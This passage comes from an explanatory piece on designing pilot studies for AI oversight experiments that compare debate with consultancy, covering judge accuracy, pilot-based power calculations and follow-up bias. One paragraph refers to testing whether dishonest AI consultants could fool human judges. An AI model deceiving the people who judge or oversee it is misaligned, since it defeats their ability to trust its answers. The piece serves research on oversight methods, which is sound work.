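| Accuracy in the comparison condition | 75% | 66% to 84% | Room for improvement is 16 to 34 points |
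| Correlation between one judge's verdicts (ρ) | 0.05 | 0 to 0.14 | With 20 judgments per judge in one condition, the sample grows by a factor of 1 to 3.7 |

The time estimate, which assumes that judges' average times have a standard deviation of four minutes, is the most useful figure in the table because time explains most of the difference in cost between published studies. The accuracy estimate is good enough to reveal a serious ceiling or floor effect. The questions are too easy if judges already get 95% right in the comparison condition, and they may be too hard for either procedure to help if judges score close to chance under both.

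A pilot's estimate of ρ is nearly useless by itself. It is safer to take a cautious value from larger studies and use the pilot only to check for something extreme, such as a few judges who guess every answer. A pilot with four questions, like each of the NYU pilots, gives even less information about how similar verdicts on the same question tend to be.

A pilot needs to count dropouts and exclusions separately and record the reason for each, because shorter sessions may reduce dropout and clearer instructions may reduce exclusions. NCCIH's *Pilot Studies*, guidance from a US health research agency, recommends including a comparison group partly because people may drop out more often under one condition. But a pilot with only three dropouts can't establish that the conditions have equal dropout rates, so the main study has to keep counting dropouts in each.

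### Why a pilot can't supply the effect size

With ten judgments per condition and accuracy near 80%, the 95% interval for the difference between two procedures extends about 35 percentage points either way. Combining the two NYU pilots doubles the sample, and in the combined data debate scored 15 points below consultancy. Even if we ignore clustering and the changes made between the pilots, the 95% interval runs from debate being 37 points worse than consultancy to 7 points better.

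Suppose debate truly raises accuracy from 75% to 85%. A pilot with ten judgments per condition has a 39% chance of showing either no gain or a loss, and a 39% chance of showing a gain of at least 20 points. It shows the true 10-point gain only 23% of the time.

Researchers who put these results into a power calculation can get almost any sample size. Liu and Yamamoto (2026) show in *How Much Should You Trust Your Power Calculation Results?* that the calculation is biased even if the pilot's estimate of the effect is correct on average, because the required sample depends on the square of the effect. For example, if the true effect is 10 points, a study needs 250 judgments per condition to detect it. Two pilots that find 5 and 15 points are correct on average, but their teams would plan for 1,090 and 97 judgments per condition, an average of almost 600.

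Liu and Yamamoto found no reliable correction for the bias, and in their simulations the estimates were usually too uncertain to be useful anyway. Even so, of 580 political science studies registered in 2024 that gave some explanation of their sample size, 84 based the expected effect on a pilot or an earlier study.

### Continuing only after a promising pilot

The problem gets worse if researchers run a main study only when the pilot looks good. Albers and Lakens (2018), in *When power analyses based on pilot data are biased*, call this follow-up bias. A team with limited money will go ahead when the pilot suggests a large effect, because the main study then looks affordable, and give up when it suggests a small one. The pilots that lead to main studies therefore tend to overestimate the effect.

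Suppose debate truly raises accuracy from 75% to 80%, and many teams each run a pilot with 50 judgments per condition, continuing only if they measure a gain of at least 10 points. About 27% of the teams will continue, and the average gain in their pilots will be 15 points, three times the true gain. A team that plans for a 15-point gain will collect 97 judgments per condition and have only 13% power to detect the true 5-point gain.

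One remedy is to plan for a smaller effect than the one observed. *Sample Size Justification*, a chapter in an online statistics textbook, describes "safeguard power", which uses the lower end of a 60% confidence interval as the planned effect. For the 10-point advantage of debate that Michael and colleagues found, the lower end is about 6 points, which raises the sample from 257 judgments per condition to about 770. According to the chapter, such a calculation is more conservative but not necessarily more accurate.

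It generally prefers to base the study's size on the smallest effect that would matter, which doesn't depend on the pilot's result. In an oversight experiment, one way to choose that effect is to ask what else the money could buy. In the earlier example of repeated judgments, asking three judges and taking the majority verdict raised accuracy from 75% to 80%. A debate that costs as much as three unaided judgments therefore has to add more than 5 points to be the better purchase, and the study should be large enough to detect a 5-point gain.

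The pilot still helps with this calculation by estimating how much scores vary. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Pilot Studies*, a guide for social scientists, relays the advice to use pilots for this rather than to estimate the size of the effect. For right-or-wrong verdicts, accuracy determines the variance, so a rough estimate of accuracy in the comparison condition is enough.

A small pilot can sometimes settle a question about a large effect. Seetahul and colleagues give the example of a manipulation that is worth using only if it makes a clearly noticeable difference. The NYU researchers' question, whether the models could fool people at all, was of this kind. It helps to write down the requirement in advance, for example that dishonest consultants must succeed at least a quarter of the time, and to plan enough dishonest consultancies to test it. The second pilot seems to have had only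 two dishonest consultancies.

### How much of the budget to spend

Medical statisticians have calculated the best size for a pilot meant to estimate how much scores vary. A small pilot gives an uncertain estimate, so the main trial needs extra people as a safety margin. A larger pilot reduces that margin but uses more people itself. In an example from *Estimating the sample size for a pilot randomised trial* (Whitehead, Julious and colleagues, 2015), a pilot with 24 people leads to a main trial with 760, for a total of 784. With 46 people in the pilot, the main trial needs 716, and the total falls to 762, of which the pilot is 6%. Using a different method, *Sample size calculations for pilot randomized trials* (2013) recommends a pilot of at least 9% of the main trial's sample.

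These figures assume the design is already settled. Khan and colleagues were still developing theirs, and 36% of their judgments went into preliminary experiments. A team with a new procedure should expect a share closer to that, while a team repeating a published one might need only 5% to 10%.

A pilot reduces the main study's sensitivity by a smaller percentage than it reduces the budget. If the full budget could detect a gain as small as 10 points, spending 10% of it on a pilot raises the smallest detectable gain to about 10.5 points, and spending 20% raises it to about 11.2. With a total budget of $20,000, a $2,000 pilot pays for itself if there is more than an 11% chance that it will reveal a fatal flaw and save the other $18,000. Given what happened at NYU, the chance for a new design seems comfortably higher than that.

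It makes sense to spend the money in stages. The researchers can first judge a few sessions themselves, then pay about five outside judges and read every transcript. They can then measure judging times and dropout with 20 paid judges, but this is worth the money only once the procedure has stopped changing.

### When pilot judgments can count in the main study

Researchers can save money by including the pilot's judgments in the final analysis, but only if they planned to do so, kept the procedure the same, and didn't use the difference between conditions to decide whether to continue. Duke Global Health Institute's *Core Guide Pilot and Feasibility Studies* (2022) distinguishes an internal pilot, which checks quantities such as the variance to see whether the planned sample is large enough, from an interim analysis, which tests the effect. An interim analysis needs the stricter thresholds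 of a group sequential design.

Suppose two procedures are equally good, and the pilot provides a quarter of the final sample. The researchers continue only if the new procedure leads by at least one standard error in the pilot, then analyse all the judgments together. The chance that a completed study finds a significant benefit rises from 2.5% to about 9%. If they leave the pilot out of the analysis, the chance stays at 2.5%.

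*Pilot-Dropping Backfires (So Daryl Bem Probably Did Not Do It)* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2018) shows that this is nevertheless an inefficient way to produce false findings. With no pilots, a researcher testing a nonexistent effect with 200 participants per study needs 4,000 participants on average to get one significant result. A researcher who drops every pilot with a p-value above 0.05 needs about 50% more, because so few pilots survive. In the example above, only about 16 of 100 useless procedures would pass the pilot, and one or two of those would end with a false benefit, compared with two or three if all 100 studies were completed. But a reader has more reason to doubt one of the 16 completed studies than one of the 100.

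Simmons and colleagues worry more about researchers who try many analyses on a pilot until one is significant, then add data and repeat that analysis. Choosing questions can have a similar effect. Handley-Miner, Bochynska and colleagues (2025), in *A call for greater transparency in piloting*, warn that researchers may keep the materials that gave large effects in pilots, so that the final result doesn't apply to other materials. If a team keeps only the questions on which debate beat consultancy, new judgments will give a fair estimate for those questions but not for others like them. Handley-Miner and colleagues recommend reporting pilots and sharing their data, which would let readers see how many versions the team tried.

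By these standards, neither the NYU researchers nor Parrish and colleagues could have pooled their pilots with a main study. The NYU team changed the questions, the model and the instructions between pilots. Parrish and colleagues set no time limit on the first two verdicts in their pilot. They also used its results to choose their judges, so luck had probably inflated the pilot scores of the judges they kept.
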